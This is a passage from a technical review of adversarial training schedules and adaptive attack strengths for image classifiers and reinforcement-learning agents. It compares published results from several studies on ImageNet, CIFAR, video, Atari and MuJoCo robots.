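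A designer can also end up with a nearly constant strength by accident. HalfCheetah's observations have 17 numbers. If a program draws perturbations uniformly at random from a 17-dimensional ball of radius η, half of them are longer than 0.96η, and only about one in 131,000 is shorter than η/2. To get a wider spread of strengths, the program has to draw the length separately from the direction.

### Undisturbed inputs

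The share of undisturbed inputs is also part of the distribution, because each one is an attack of strength zero. Besides leaving half of each batch of 32 images clean, Kurakin and colleagues gave each attacked image only 0.3 times the weight of a clean one in the training loss:

Loss = (sum of clean losses + 0.3 × sum of attacked losses) / (16 + 0.3 × 16)

Clean images therefore carried 77% of the weight and attacked images 23%. Only 28% of the attacked images had strengths above 8, so those images carried less than 7% of the total weight.

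In the 26-feature problem, these weights would undo most of the protection. The best t rises to about 0.22, and accuracy is 96% with no attack but only 35% at ε = 0.5, close to the 29% for a rule trained without attacks. Kurakin and colleagues' network did much better at its maximum strength, but only against single-step attacks like those it had trained on. A network may need only a few strong examples to learn to resist such easy attacks.

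They found it important to mix clean and attacked images in each batch. Earlier work on smaller datasets had replaced whole batches with attacked images without losing accuracy on clean ones, but the mixture worked better on ImageNet.

For an agent, the corresponding choice is how many time steps to attack. Zhang and colleagues tried two shares in their 2020 study, as baselines for their own method. They trained PPO agents at a constant limit with an attack on either half or all of the steps. Each cell of the table gives the average return with no attack, followed by the return under the most damaging of five attacks:

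| Robot | Ordinary training | Half the steps attacked | All steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 174 / 42 | 6 / 4 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | −11 / −12 | −113 / −115 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 234 / 98 | 141 / 113 |

The adversarially trained agents barely learned to move, regardless of what share of steps the attack disturbed. They did badly even at the strength used in training, so specialising to that strength doesn't explain the failure. Leaving half the steps clean helped a little, but the agents still did badly.

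The Atari results were similar. A Pong agent trained with attacks on half its frames scored 10.1 with no attack and −21, the lowest possible score, under attacks of magnitude 1/255. An ordinary agent scored 21 with no attack and also −21 under attack.

These results don't show that attacking half the steps always fails. The attack on the PPO agents looked for observations that the agent's value network rated low, and those don't necessarily lead to bad actions. Schott and colleagues' agents learned to run on HalfCheetah under a different attack at a constant strength.

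### How often to draw a new strength

Kurakin and colleagues drew a strength for each image, while Kinfu and Vidal drew one for each batch of video clips. When each image has its own draw, every update to the network averages over many strengths, whereas with one draw per batch, one update might train the network to resist weak attacks and the next to resist strong ones. These differences partly cancel over many batches. However, with one draw per batch, batch normalisation also calculates its averages from clips attacked at the same strength, which Kurakin and colleagues' mixed batches avoid. Kinfu and Vidal did not try a separate draw for each clip, so their results don't show whether the choice matters.

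How often the strength is drawn matters more for an agent, because an episode is a sequence of connected steps. Suppose the program draws η uniformly between 0 and 0.3. If it draws once per episode, a third of episodes have attacks weaker than 0.1 from start to finish. If it draws again at each of HalfCheetah's 1,000 steps, the average strength is between 0.14 and 0.16 in nearly every episode. The agent then never experiences a whole episode of weak attacks or of strong ones, although tests at a constant strength consist of such episodes.

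Drawing a new strength at every step can also remove the easy episodes from which an agent learns where the rewards are. In the narrow bridge example, crossing might take ten steps, and a beginner might get across only if every attack is weaker than 0.05. One draw in six is that weak. The beginner can then cross in one episode out of six with one draw per episode, but in only about one out of 60 million with a new draw at each step, because all ten draws have to be weak. A less fragile beginner would also cross less often with a new draw at each step, but the drop would be smaller.

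Drawing once per episode also gives a policy with memory something to infer. In the 26-feature problem, the policy could multiply the strong feature by the average of the weak ones. Whatever the label, this product has an average of

(1 − ε)(0.3 − ε)

which is about 0.13 at ε = 0.15 and zero at ε = 0.3. Telling these two strengths apart with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 50 independent observations. A robot would need more, because its successive observations overlap.

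If the program draws a new strength at each step, earlier strengths carry no information about the current one. Memory can still help, because the policy can use the robot's recent motion to predict roughly what the current reading should be and discount a reading that is far from the prediction.

A policy with memory that trains on one strength per episode may depend on that strength staying constant, which an attacker could exploit. Drawing a new strength every 50 or 100 steps would be a compromise, since it gives the policy time to estimate the strength but teaches it that the strength can change.

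### The same budgets in different orders

Kinfu and Vidal compared three ways of varying the budget while training their video networks. All three used budgets from 0 to 12.

One network trained on a budget that rose from 0 to 12, and another on a budget that fell from 12 to 0. For the remaining network, the program drew a budget at random for each batch from 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 12. The probability of each budget was its share of the total loss:

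P(εᵢ) = L(εᵢ) / (L(0) + L(2) + … + L(12))

where L(ε) is the network's loss on the training clips when the attack has budget ε. Stronger attacks usually cause higher losses, so they came up more often. The program recalculated the probabilities every ten epochs.

The table gives the percentage of test clips classified correctly, with the earlier result for a constant budget of 12 for comparison:

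| Training budget | No attack | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 12 | 34.3 | 24.8 | 17.8 | 13.5 | 12.1 |
| Random, 0 to 12 | 54.5 | 38.3 | 25.7 | 18.7 | 16.0 |
| Falling, 12 to 0 | 47.8 | 24.4 | 11.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| Rising, 0 to 12 | 61.1 | 42.2 | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.2 |

The rising and falling schedules cover the same range, but the rising one gave about three times the accuracy at ε = 12 and ε = 15. It was also 13 points more accurate on undisturbed clips. The network may have done badly against strong attacks under the falling schedule because it last met them early in training, but forgetting can't explain its lower accuracy on undisturbed clips, since training ended with them. Starting with strong attacks probably did damage that the later, easier training didn't repair, which would fit the poor results of training at ε = 12 throughout.

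The network trained with random budgets scored higher than one trained with a constant budget of 12 at every strength. Compared with a network trained with a constant budget of 8, it scored almost ten points lower on undisturbed clips and about five points higher at 12 and 15. This supports sampling over always training at the top of the range, but the network also influenced the distribution its budgets were drawn from. Kinfu and Vidal argued that uniform sampling could leave a network more robust to some budgets than to others, but they did not test this with a uniformly sampled network.

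On video, the rising schedule beat random sampling at all five strengths, by 6.6 points with no attack and 1.2 points at ε = 15. The schedule did not stop overfitting, since the gap between training and validation accuracy kept growing as the budget rose.

Kurakin and colleagues tested the simplest rising schedule, training on clean images alone for up to 40,000 of about 150,000 steps before adding attacks. Accuracy on clean images changed by no more than 0.2 points, but the longer delays lowered accuracy against strong attacks by up to four points. A late start can therefore leave too little time to learn from the strongest attacks.

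### Starting from a network trained on weaker attacks

On some tasks, a network can't learn to resist strong attacks unless it has first learned to resist weaker ones. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained MNIST networks from random starting weights at strengths above about 0.35, the training loss hardly fell. Changing the network design, the optimiser or the learning rate made little difference.

Training succeeded when it started from a network already trained at strength 0.3, and five more epochs at the higher strength were enough. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not work, so the benefit came specifically from earlier training against attacks.

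To explain this, they examined the loss along a straight line between the starting weights θ₀ and the final weights θ₁:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α from 0 to 1

From random weights, the loss along this line was bowl-shaped at small strengths, but at large strengths it had bumps that could trap training. From the weights trained at 0.3, the loss was close to bowl-shaped even at large strengths. This evidence is only suggestive, because the line is one path through a space with many dimensions.

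On MNIST, raising the perturbation strength gradually from 0 to 0.4 during training worked as well as raising it in one jump from 0.3 to 0.4. The gradually trained network correctly classified 98% of clean digits, 95% of those perturbed at 0.3 and 91% of those perturbed at 0.4. A network trained constantly at 0.3 did no better on clean digits or at 0.3 and much worse at 0.4, with scores of 98%, 91% and 15%.

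The results on CIFAR-10 photographs were quite different. The table gives accuracies in per cent under a 200-step attack:

| Training strength | No attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 throughout | 87 | 53 | 18 | 1 |
| 8/255, then 16/255 | 75 | 56 | 32 | 10 |
| 8/255, then 32/255 | 33 | 28 | 24 | 16 |

Raising the training strength from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on clean images by 12 points but slightly improved accuracy against 8/255 perturbations, in line with Sridhar and colleagues' advice to train above the expected strength. Raising it to 32/255 cut clean accuracy to 33% and nearly halved accuracy at 8/255. Five epochs at the final strength erased much of what the network had learned in 150 epochs at the weaker one. Some of the loss may have occurred because Shaeiri and colleagues left out data augmentation, the random alteration of training images,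 in those five epochs.

They also tried several gradual ramps on CIFAR-10, including linear and exponential ones. The resulting networks either resisted attacks poorly or overfitted.

### Weaker attacks without smaller perturbations

A schedule that increases the perturbation magnitude also makes the attack harder to resist. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), separates these two effects by keeping the maximum perturbation at 8/255 throughout training and varying how thoroughly the attack searches within that limit.

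The method measures how much further an attack could raise the loss L from its current image x′, if the loss were a straight-line function around that image:

c(x′) = ε‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇L(x′)

The first term is the largest rise in loss that a perturbation within the budget could produce, and the second is the part the current perturbation already achieves. When c is zero, following the gradient can't improve the attack. During training, the attack on each image stops as soon as c falls below a threshold. The threshold starts high, so early attacks are only roughly optimized, and it falls steadily to zero.

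In a simpler test, Wang and colleagues replaced ten-step attacks with single-step FGSM attacks for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The final network was more robust than one trained on ten-step attacks from the start. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, so the early perturbations were at least as large as the later ones, but in less effective directions. Some of the benefit of a rising magnitude may therefore come from using weaker attacks early in training, which a designer could do without varying the magnitude.

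### A range of strengths for each image

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) went through a range of strengths separately for each training image. Their attack moves brightness between neighbouring pixels, and they measured its strength as the amount of brightness moved times the distance. A strength of 0.1 is equivalent to moving 10% of an image's brightness by one pixel.

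They wanted to avoid a "robustness cliff", where a network resists attacks up to its training strength and fails just above it. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Start the attack at a minimum strength, ε_min.
2. If the network still classifies the image correctly after five attack steps, multiply the strength by a constant factor and continue.
3. Stop at the first perturbation that fools the network, or after 50 steps, and train on the result.

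On MNIST, the strength started at 0.1 and grew by a factor of 1.4 each time, to a maximum of about 2.1. On CIFAR-10, it grew from 0.01 to 0.38 by factors of 1.5. Multiplying by a constant factor places most of the levels near the bottom of the range. Seven of the ten levels on MNIST are below half the maximum, about the same proportion as in Kurakin and colleagues' half-normal distribution. But how often the network trains at each level depends on where it fails, so the distribution of training strengths changes as it learns.

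Stopping at the first successful attack also helps keep overly distorted images out of training. If an image fools the network at a strength of 0.2, the network never trains on it at 2.1, where it might be unrecognisable.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 76% of images correctly at a strength of 0.1, compared with 3% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean images was 80.7%, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, no strength that Wong and colleagues tested reduced the network's accuracy to zero. They did not train a network at a constant strength with the same attack, so the results show that training over a range of strengths works, but not that it made a sharp drop in accuracy more gradual.

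### Schedules for agents

Zhang and colleagues' training method, SA-PPO, ramps up the perturbation limit from zero to its target over the first three-quarters of training and then holds it constant. On Hopper, the agent trained for two million steps and spent the last half million at the target limit of 0.075.

SA-PPO agents learned where the adversarially trained PPO agents had failed. On Humanoid, one version had a return of 6,624 with no attack and 6,074 under the strongest of the five attacks. This improvement isn't due to the ramp alone, since SA-PPO also replaces attacks during training with a penalty on how far a disturbance could change the agent's action. Zhang and colleagues also tested each robot at only one limit, which isn't enough to establish a robustness profile.

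In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues gradually increased how often attacks happen instead of how large they are. At each time step, the program attacks with probability φ. Over 2,000 training iterations, φ starts at 0 and rises every 200 iterations, up to 0.1 when the attacks push the robot's true state and 0.5 when they change physical properties such as mass and friction. The published results don't cover attacks on observations.

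Mandlekar and colleagues write that this schedule was necessary for their policies to converge. Even so, results varied so much between runs that they trained 15 agents of each type and reported the one with the best learning curve.

On the inverted pendulum, a pole-balancing task, their agents seemed to specialise by attack frequency. The adversarially trained agent did best at the frequencies it had trained on, but an agent trained on random disturbances performed better when attacks were more frequent. The disturbances in these experiments varied in size because the program multiplied the gradient by a constant without first scaling it to a standard length, so steeper gradients gave larger disturbances.

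Wu and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum*, provide the clearest comparison of schedules for agents attacked through their observations. They trained DQN agents on four Atari games and found that simply raising the limit worked "extremely poorly". Their own schedule adds selection between the steps:

1. Start with an agent that already resists small perturbations, in most cases a RADIAL-DQN agent that is robust up to 3/255.
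2. Train at the next limit, usually 1/255 higher, up to K times from the same starting agent.
3. Keep the agent with the best score.
4. Continue to the next limit, or skip ahead to the lowest limit that the agent can't yet resist.

The score in step 3 is

V = R₀ + ½(R at the current limit + R at the previous limit)

where R₀ is the return with no attack. Wu and Vorobeychik found that agents with a high R₀ were more stable in later stages, so they made it part of the test.

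The table shows average scores in the game BankHeist under the most damaging of four attacks. "Selective" means that the schedule kept the best of several runs:

| Schedule | No attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant limit | 1,271 | 129 | 6 | 0 |
| Plain ramp | 1,311 | 245 | 1 | 0 |
| Selective ramp, no skipping | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 |
| Selective ramp, skipping where possible | 1,308 | 1,096 | 664 | 587 |
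| Selective ramp with RADIAL, then with attacks | 1,215 | 1,093 | 1,011 | 962 |

Under attack, the plain ramp improved on a constant limit only at 5/255. In RoadRunner it was again better at 5/255, scoring 37,745 against the constant limit's 20,160, but both agents scored almost nothing at 10/255. These scores overstate the plain ramp's performance, because its final agents did so badly that Wu and Vorobeychik reported the best agent from any point during the ramp. In Pong, the plain ramp's agent lost completely at 20/255, while the selective ramp's agent still scored a perfect 21 at 25/255.

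Skipping intermediate strengths produced a better BankHeist agent at 15/255 but a worse one at 10/255. An agent evidently doesn't have to train at every strength to become robust at a higher one, and skipping some saves time. Choosing the next strength from the agent's own results makes the schedule partly adaptive.

The comparison favours the selective schedule in two ways. The selective ramp started from a robust agent, whereas the plain ramp and the constant limit started from ordinary ones, and Shaeiri and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could matter a great deal. The selective schedule could also use up to K runs at each limit, so the total amount of training differed even though Wu and Vorobeychik gave every run the same 4.5 million frames. Running the complete plain ramp several times from the same RADIAL-DQN agent and choosing among the results would show what selecting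 at each step adds.

### Does a ramp prevent specialisation?

A ramp that ends at a constant strength trains the network on weak perturbations first, so it could prevent specialisation if the network retained what it learned from them. The evidence suggests that the ramp mainly makes training at the final strength possible.

In Kinfu and Vidal's experiments, a rising budget gave higher accuracy than constant training at ε = 12. The relative gains were 78% with no attack, 64% at ε = 8, 56% at ε = 12 and 42% at ε = 15. If the main benefit had been retaining what the network learned from weak attacks, accuracy should have improved little at ε = 12 and above. Gains at every tested strength fit better with the explanation that a gentle start helps the network learn.

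Shaeiri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks show more directly that early training on weak attacks gives no lasting protection. The network that finished training at 32/255 was the best of the three at that strength and by far the worst at 8/255, so it was specialised in the relative sense. It wasn't specialised in the absolute sense, because its accuracy didn't dip at weaker strengths. The MNIST network kept its accuracy at weak strengths, but resisting strong attacks on MNIST seems to reduce accuracy elsewhere only slightly.

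Similarly, on HalfCheetah, the return of Oikarinen and colleagues' SA-PPO agent barely changed with perturbation strength and was well below the ordinary agent's at weak strengths. If the agent trained with SA-PPO's usual ramp, starting at zero did not preserve the higher return possible at weak strengths. The lack of a dip doesn't show that the ramp helped either, because the SA-PPO penalty covers every perturbation up to the limit.

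Wu and Vorobeychik's selective agents kept high scores with no attack, but their training rewarded this throughout. The loss on undisturbed frames always had at least half the weight, and the selection score included the undisturbed return at every stage. A designer who wants good performance over a range of strengths should therefore keep weak attacks and undisturbed inputs in training until the end, even when attack strength has to be raised gradually to reach the strongest attacks.

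## Can the agent's own performance set the attack strength?

The distributions and schedules in the previous section mostly do not depend on the agent's situation, so at a given point in training, an agent in a safe position faces the same range of magnitudes as one in a critical position. An adaptive magnitude depends on the agent or its situation. Schott and colleagues built an adaptive method for their 2026 study, and on HalfCheetah it outperformed both constant-magnitude and sampled-magnitude training, though it is less clear whether adaptation was the reason.

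### One range for every state

Using one distribution of attack strengths everywhere is wasteful because the agent can tolerate stronger attacks in some places than in others. On the narrow bridge, strong attacks can stop it from learning to cross. On open ground, many neighbouring positions lead to much the same future, so the agent can recover even when an attack hides nearly everything it sees.

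Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can learn to cope with magnitudes up to 0.3 on open ground but only up to 0.05 on the bridge. If the program draws η uniformly between 0 and 0.3, five out of six draws on the bridge are too strong to learn from. If it draws between 0 and 0.05, the agent can learn to cross, but it never practises against the stronger attacks it could learn to resist on open ground. Any upper limit between 0.05 and 0.3 causes both problems.

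### What the attack has to preserve

Schott and colleagues limit the damage an attack can do instead of fixing its size. For each state and action, let Q₀ be the best return an agent could achieve with no attack, and Q_worst the best it could achieve against the worst attack within the budget. An attack is α-reward-preserving if the best policy against it can still achieve

Q ≥ Q_worst + α(Q₀ − Q_worst)

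where α is between 0 and 1. If the best return is 100 with no attack and 20 under the worst one, an attack with α = 0.6 has to leave at least 68 within reach. Setting α = 0 allows every attack in the budget, and α = 1 allows only attacks that would cost a fully prepared agent nothing.

The budget affects which lessons the agent can learn. Suppose it is so large that the worst attack reduces every action to the same minimum return, R_min. The lower limit then becomes

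(1 − α)R_min + αQ₀

which ranks all actions in the same order as Q₀ does. Schott and colleagues prove that the agent's best route then stays the same as without an attack. It can learn to walk more steadily over the bridge, but it has no reason to prefer a detour. For the agent to learn that, the budget has to be small enough that some routes are still safer than others under the worst attack.

### From the definition to an algorithm

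Nobody knows the best possible policies for HalfCheetah, so the algorithm uses a reference policy, which is a lagging copy of the agent. After each round of training, the copy's weights move a tenth of the way towards the agent's. Two critics estimate the reference policy's return, one for an attack that keeps the same magnitude from now on, and the other for an attack that uses magnitude η now and follows the adaptive rule afterwards.

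At every time step, the program chooses a magnitude as follows:

1. The constant-magnitude critic estimates the return at η = 0 and at the budget η_B. With α = 0.6, the program sets a threshold 60% of the way from the lower estimate to the higher one.
2. The adaptive critic predicts the return for 40 candidate magnitudes. The first is η_B, and each of the others is 0.75 times the one before.
3. The program takes the largest candidate whose predicted return reaches the threshold, and calls it η*.
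4. It draws η from an exponential distribution with rate −ln(0.01)/η*, and replaces any draw above a cap, η_B+, with the cap.

With η_B = 0.3, the candidates are 0.3, 0.225, 0.169 and so on, down to about 0.000004. Only seven exceed 0.05, so the program can adjust weak attacks much more finely than strong ones.

The program draws a magnitude at random, instead of always using η*, because the critics need examples from the whole range to predict returns accurately. The draws are usually far below η*. For η* = 0.3, the rate is 4.605/0.3 ≈ 15.35, so the mean draw is 1/15.35 ≈ 0.065, and 1% of draws exceed 0.3. The table compares this with a uniform distribution over the same range, and with the exponential distribution for a more delicate state where η* is 0.1:

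| Magnitude | Uniform, 0 to 0.3 | Exponential, η* = 0.3 | Exponential, η* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 16.7% | 53.6% | 90.0% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 33.3% | 36.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | 50.0% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Above 0.3 | 0% | 1.0% | almost 0% |

Since η* can never exceed η_B, a mean of 0.065 is the highest that any state can have with this budget.

The critics keep learning as the agent changes. For each recorded step, the adaptive critic reduces the square of

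δ = Q(s, η) − r − γE[Q(s′, η′)]

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and η′ is the magnitude that the current rule would draw there. The agent collected these steps, but the critic has to describe the reference policy. The program therefore weights each step by how likely the reference policy was to take the same action, divided by how likely the agent was to take it.

### Results on HalfCheetah

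Schott and colleagues first tested the attack on an agent that was no longer learning. A smaller α made the perturbations larger on average and lowered the agent's return. As α approached 1, the return rose to its level without an attack. The rule controlled the damage as intended, at least when the agent wasn't learning.

Schott and colleagues then trained an agent for 20 million steps without attacks and another 30 million under attack, with three runs per setting. Agents trained with α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the whole range of test magnitudes. The best used α = 0.6, a budget of 0.3 and a cap of 0.5. They found that setting the cap above the budget helped because the agent then occasionally faced very hard attacks. Even with η* at its maximum, only about one draw in 2,200 reached the cap.

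This agent beat the constant-magnitude and uniformly trained agents at every test magnitude in the study's main comparison, which uses only the critic-based attack. The slight wins by agents tailored to one magnitude appear in the appendix, which adds two other attack methods that may explain those wins.

The tuning may also have favoured the adaptive method. Schott and colleagues tuned three hyperparameters for it (α, the budget and the cap), but only the maximum magnitude for uniform sampling. With three runs per setting, the best of many combinations is more likely to lead partly by luck.

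### Adaptation or a different distribution?

Unlike uniform sampling, the adaptive agent's training used magnitudes that depended on the state and came from a distribution that strongly favours weak attacks. Schott and colleagues report no agent trained on an exponential distribution that ignores the state, so their results do not show how much each difference contributed to the gain.

The shape of the distribution could explain a good deal by itself. Even where η* was 0.3, half of the draws were below 0.045, so the agent got plenty of practice in nearly normal conditions. It also met some attacks above 0.2, the highest strength tested in the appendix. A uniform distribution with a mean of 0.065 couldn't provide both, because it would have to stop at 0.13 and the agent would never meet an attack of 0.15.

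HalfCheetah is also an odd choice for testing whether it helps to adapt the attack strength to the state, because it has no obvious equivalent of a bridge and a fall doesn't end the episode. Some positions are probably more critical than others, such as when it is about to land on its back, but a robot whose episode ends when it falls would be a better test.

To separate the two explanations, one could record the values of η* from an adaptive run and assign them to states at random in a second run. This would preserve the overall distribution of values but remove their link to the state. Kim and colleagues' test with an average magnitude doesn't separate the explanations for classifiers, because it removed both the variation in magnitude and the link to the image.

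### An earlier rule based on actions

Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, proposed an adaptive rule called A2P-SAC, which disturbs the agent's actions instead of its observations. A second policy, the adversary, proposes a harmful action ā, and the robot carries out a mixture of this and the agent's own action a:

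(1 − w)a + wā

The weight w plays the part of the attack strength. It starts at 0.1 and stays between 0 and 1. The program compares d, the current distance between the two actions, with a moving average of past distances, d_avg, and updates the weight by

w ← w + c·sgn(d_avg − d)·σ(|d_avg − d|)

where c is a small constant and σ sets the size of the change. The weight rises when the two actions are closer together than usual and falls when they are further apart.

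Schott and colleagues describe A2P-SAC as strengthening the attack when the agent performs well and weakening it when training becomes unstable. That is the aim, but the formula contains no return, so it responds to performance only indirectly. Liu and colleagues' own explanation is also confusing, because they write that an adversarial action close to the agent's calls for a weaker attack, but their formula then makes w larger. The formula makes more sense as a stabiliser. The mixture moves the action by w·d, so raising w when d shrinks keeps the disturbance from shrinking too.

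Liu and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Humanoid, with five runs on each. They then tested the agents on robots with altered mass and friction, in 121 combinations per task. A2P-SAC outperformed both ordinary training and training with a constant w in all four tasks, most clearly on Hopper and Walker. These tests measure how well an agent copes with physical changes to the robot and its friction, which may not predict how well it copes with a range of attack magnitudes.

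Liu and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that the HalfCheetah study lacks. In one version of their method, they drew w at random in each training epoch, and the resulting agents were less robust than the adaptive ones. This is some evidence that adaptation itself helps. It would be stronger if the random weights had followed the same distribution as the adaptive ones, but Liu and colleagues say only that the range was "suitable".

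Their test of the moving average suggests the opposite. The setting β controls how slowly the average changes. On Hopper, the best value, 0.5, gave a return of 3,043 with no attack and 2,621 when an attack disturbed the observations. With β = 1, the returns were 2,972 and 2,566, a negligible difference given standard deviations of about 800 under attack. But at β = 1 the average stays at its starting value of zero. Every distance is then larger than the average, so by the published formula w can only fall, until the attack disappears. If the code follows the formula, an agent whose attacks faded did about as well on this test as the best adaptive agent.

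### A separate strength for each image

Classifiers can adapt more directly, because the same training images recur in every epoch. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, store a separate perturbation budget for each image because a constant budget can make robustness impossible for some images. For some CIFAR-10 photographs of birds, a change of 8/255 per pixel is enough to produce an image of a deer, so no classifier can be robust at that budget and also classify the deer correctly.

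In each epoch, the program attacks each image with a slightly larger budget than last time. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the program raises the budget. If not, it tries the old budget, keeping it if the network withstands that attack and lowering it otherwise. It then averages the result with the previous value so that the budget changes smoothly. Images that ended up with small budgets were often ambiguous to people as well.

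Compared with a constant budget of 8/255, this raised a ResNet-18 network's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 83.2% to 87.3%, but lowered its accuracy under 1,000-step attacks from 42.4% to 41.2%. Both changes were larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Clean accuracy rose from 55.1% to 63.9%, and accuracy under attack fell from 19.9% to 17.1%.

Balaji and colleagues also measured robustness profiles. Of the networks trained with constant budgets, the one trained at 8/255 did relatively well against strong attacks and poorly against weak ones, while the one trained at 2/255 did the opposite. The adaptive network was slightly worse than the 2/255 network against weak attacks and the best of all against stronger ones.

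On ImageNet, however, the adaptive network did not keep its lead at high strengths. The table gives the percentages correct for a ResNet-50, with test strengths in units of 1/255:

| Training | No attack | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 16 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 35.8 |
| Instance-adaptive | 62.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 39.9 | 22.7 |

The adaptive network gained almost 12 points of accuracy on clean images and lost 13 under attacks at the maximum strength. Training at a lower constant strength might have produced a similar trade-off. Balaji and colleagues ruled this out on CIFAR by training networks at constant budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, in steps of 1/255, and showing that the adaptive network had a better combination of clean and robust accuracy. Their main ImageNet comparison includes only one constant budget.

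### A target loss

*Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) sets a fixed target, ρ, for the network's loss on each attacked image and lets the perturbation budget vary. For each image, the budget starts at zero and grows in increments of 2/255, with three attack steps at each level. The attack stops when the loss reaches ρ or the budget reaches a maximum. As the network becomes more robust, the attack needs a larger budget to reach the same loss, so the training strength rises without a schedule.

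With the usual cross-entropy loss, a target of 1.5 means that the network gives the correct class a probability of e^−1.5, or 22%, under attack. Training failed to converge when the target, ρ, was above 2.2. Assigning equal probability to ten classes gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.3, so with a target that high, the attack has to make the network's predictions little better than guessing.

The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent against attacks of 8/255. The first three columns of results are for the network at its most robust point in training, and the last is for the end of training. The adaptive networks all used ρ = 1.5:

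| Training budget | No attack | 20-step attack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 8/255 | 82.0 | 52.6 | 48.2 | 42.9 |
| Adaptive, up to 8/255 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 45.5 | 42.8 |
| Adaptive, up to 14/255 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 48.6 | 46.5 |
| Adaptive, up to 20/255 | 71.9 | 56.1 | 46.0 | 44.9 |

With a maximum of 8/255, the rule can only weaken attacks. This didn't reduce accuracy under the 20-step attack, but accuracy under AutoAttack, the stronger test, fell by almost three points. This casts some doubt on the instance-adaptive results as well, because that method also uses weaker attacks on fragile images, and Balaji and colleagues tested it mainly with multi-step gradient attacks.

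Raising the maximum to 14/255 brought the best AutoAttack score just above that of constant training, but lowered accuracy on clean images by five points. The benefit was clearer at the end of training, when the adaptive network had lost much less of its robustness. But Yu and colleagues compare these networks with a constant budget of 8/255, and Sridhar and colleagues had found that training above the test strength helps by itself. As on HalfCheetah, a comparison with a matching non-adaptive budget would be needed to show that the adaptation was responsible.

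Yu and colleagues give one good reason for adapting the attack strength to the network. A constant budget of 40/255 made training collapse in a PreAct ResNet-18 but not in the larger Wide ResNet-34-10. A designer using a constant budget would therefore have to search for a suitable value for every network.

### A 2026 rule based on confidence

In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues adapt the budget to the network's confidence in the correct class. They first experimented with single-step training, dividing each batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images into four groups by confidence and raising one group's budget from 8/255 to 16/255. Training stayed stable when a high-confidence group got the larger budget, but using it on low-confidence images could cause catastrophic overfitting. In another test, lowering the budget to 4/255 for only the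 four lowest-confidence images in each batch improved accuracy by 1.1 points on clean images and by almost half a point under multi-step attacks.

Their method, DDG, therefore gives confident images larger budgets. For an image with rank r in the batch, the budget in units of 1/255 is

8 + 2[tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r)]

The formula gives a budget of about 4 at one end of the ranking and 12 at the other. Zhao and colleagues rank images from most to least confident, but the formula matches their description only if the ranking starts with the least confident, because otherwise the confident images get the small budgets. In either order, the function is flat in the middle, so about 112 of the 128 images in the batch still train at a nearly constant budget close to 8.

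DDG scored 59.3% under 50-step attacks at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TDAT, an earlier single-step method. DDG also changes the training labels of misclassified images and adds a term to the loss, so the varying budget explains only part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues tested image classifiers, but an agent has no correct label from which to measure confidence.

### Costs and failures

The rules differ in what they measure and in how much work that takes:

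| Method | What sets the strength | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-preserving attacks | Predicted return in the current state | Two critics, a lagging copy of the agent, and 40 candidates to assess at each step |
| A2P-SAC | Distance between the agent's action and the adversary's | A second policy to train |
| Instance-adaptive training | Whether the network withstands an attack on the image | Two or three attacks per image instead of one |
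| Strength-adaptive training | Loss on the attacked image | Up to 21 attack steps per image for a maximum of 14/255 |
| DDG | Confidence compared with the rest of the batch | One ranking per batch |

Reward-preserving attacks are the most complex to implement because an agent in a continuous world almost never returns to exactly the same state. The program can't store an attack strength for each state as it can for each image, so a critic has to predict the strength.

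If the critics fall behind the agent, their predictions become inaccurate in the new states it reaches. Schott and colleagues warn that the chosen attack strengths may then drop to zero or jump to the maximum, and that the agent may lose its robustness or even its ability to run.

A likely reason the errors would be so extreme is that a single disturbance usually matters little over a long run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state is worth 500 without attacks and 300 under constant attacks at the budget, so that the threshold for α = 0.6 is 420. If the strongest single disturbance lowers the value by two points, the predictions for all 40 candidates lie within two points of one another. An error of half a per cent in the critic could then move η* from one end of the range to the other. On a bridge, a single disturbance can lower the value far more, so the choice is clearer.

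Instance-adaptive training has a similar weakness at the start. An untrained network fails on almost every image, so the budgets shrink rapidly before it has learned anything. Balaji and colleagues avoid this with a warm-up at a constant budget, usually for ten epochs. Without the warm-up, accuracy under 1,000-step attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.2% to 38.1%, although clean accuracy rose by more than two points.

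Adapting to the wrong quantity can also fail. ATAS, which adapts to gradient length, did badly at 12/255 in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. The standard deviation across runs was almost ten points, so some runs kept much more of their robustness than others, and a single run could have been misleading.

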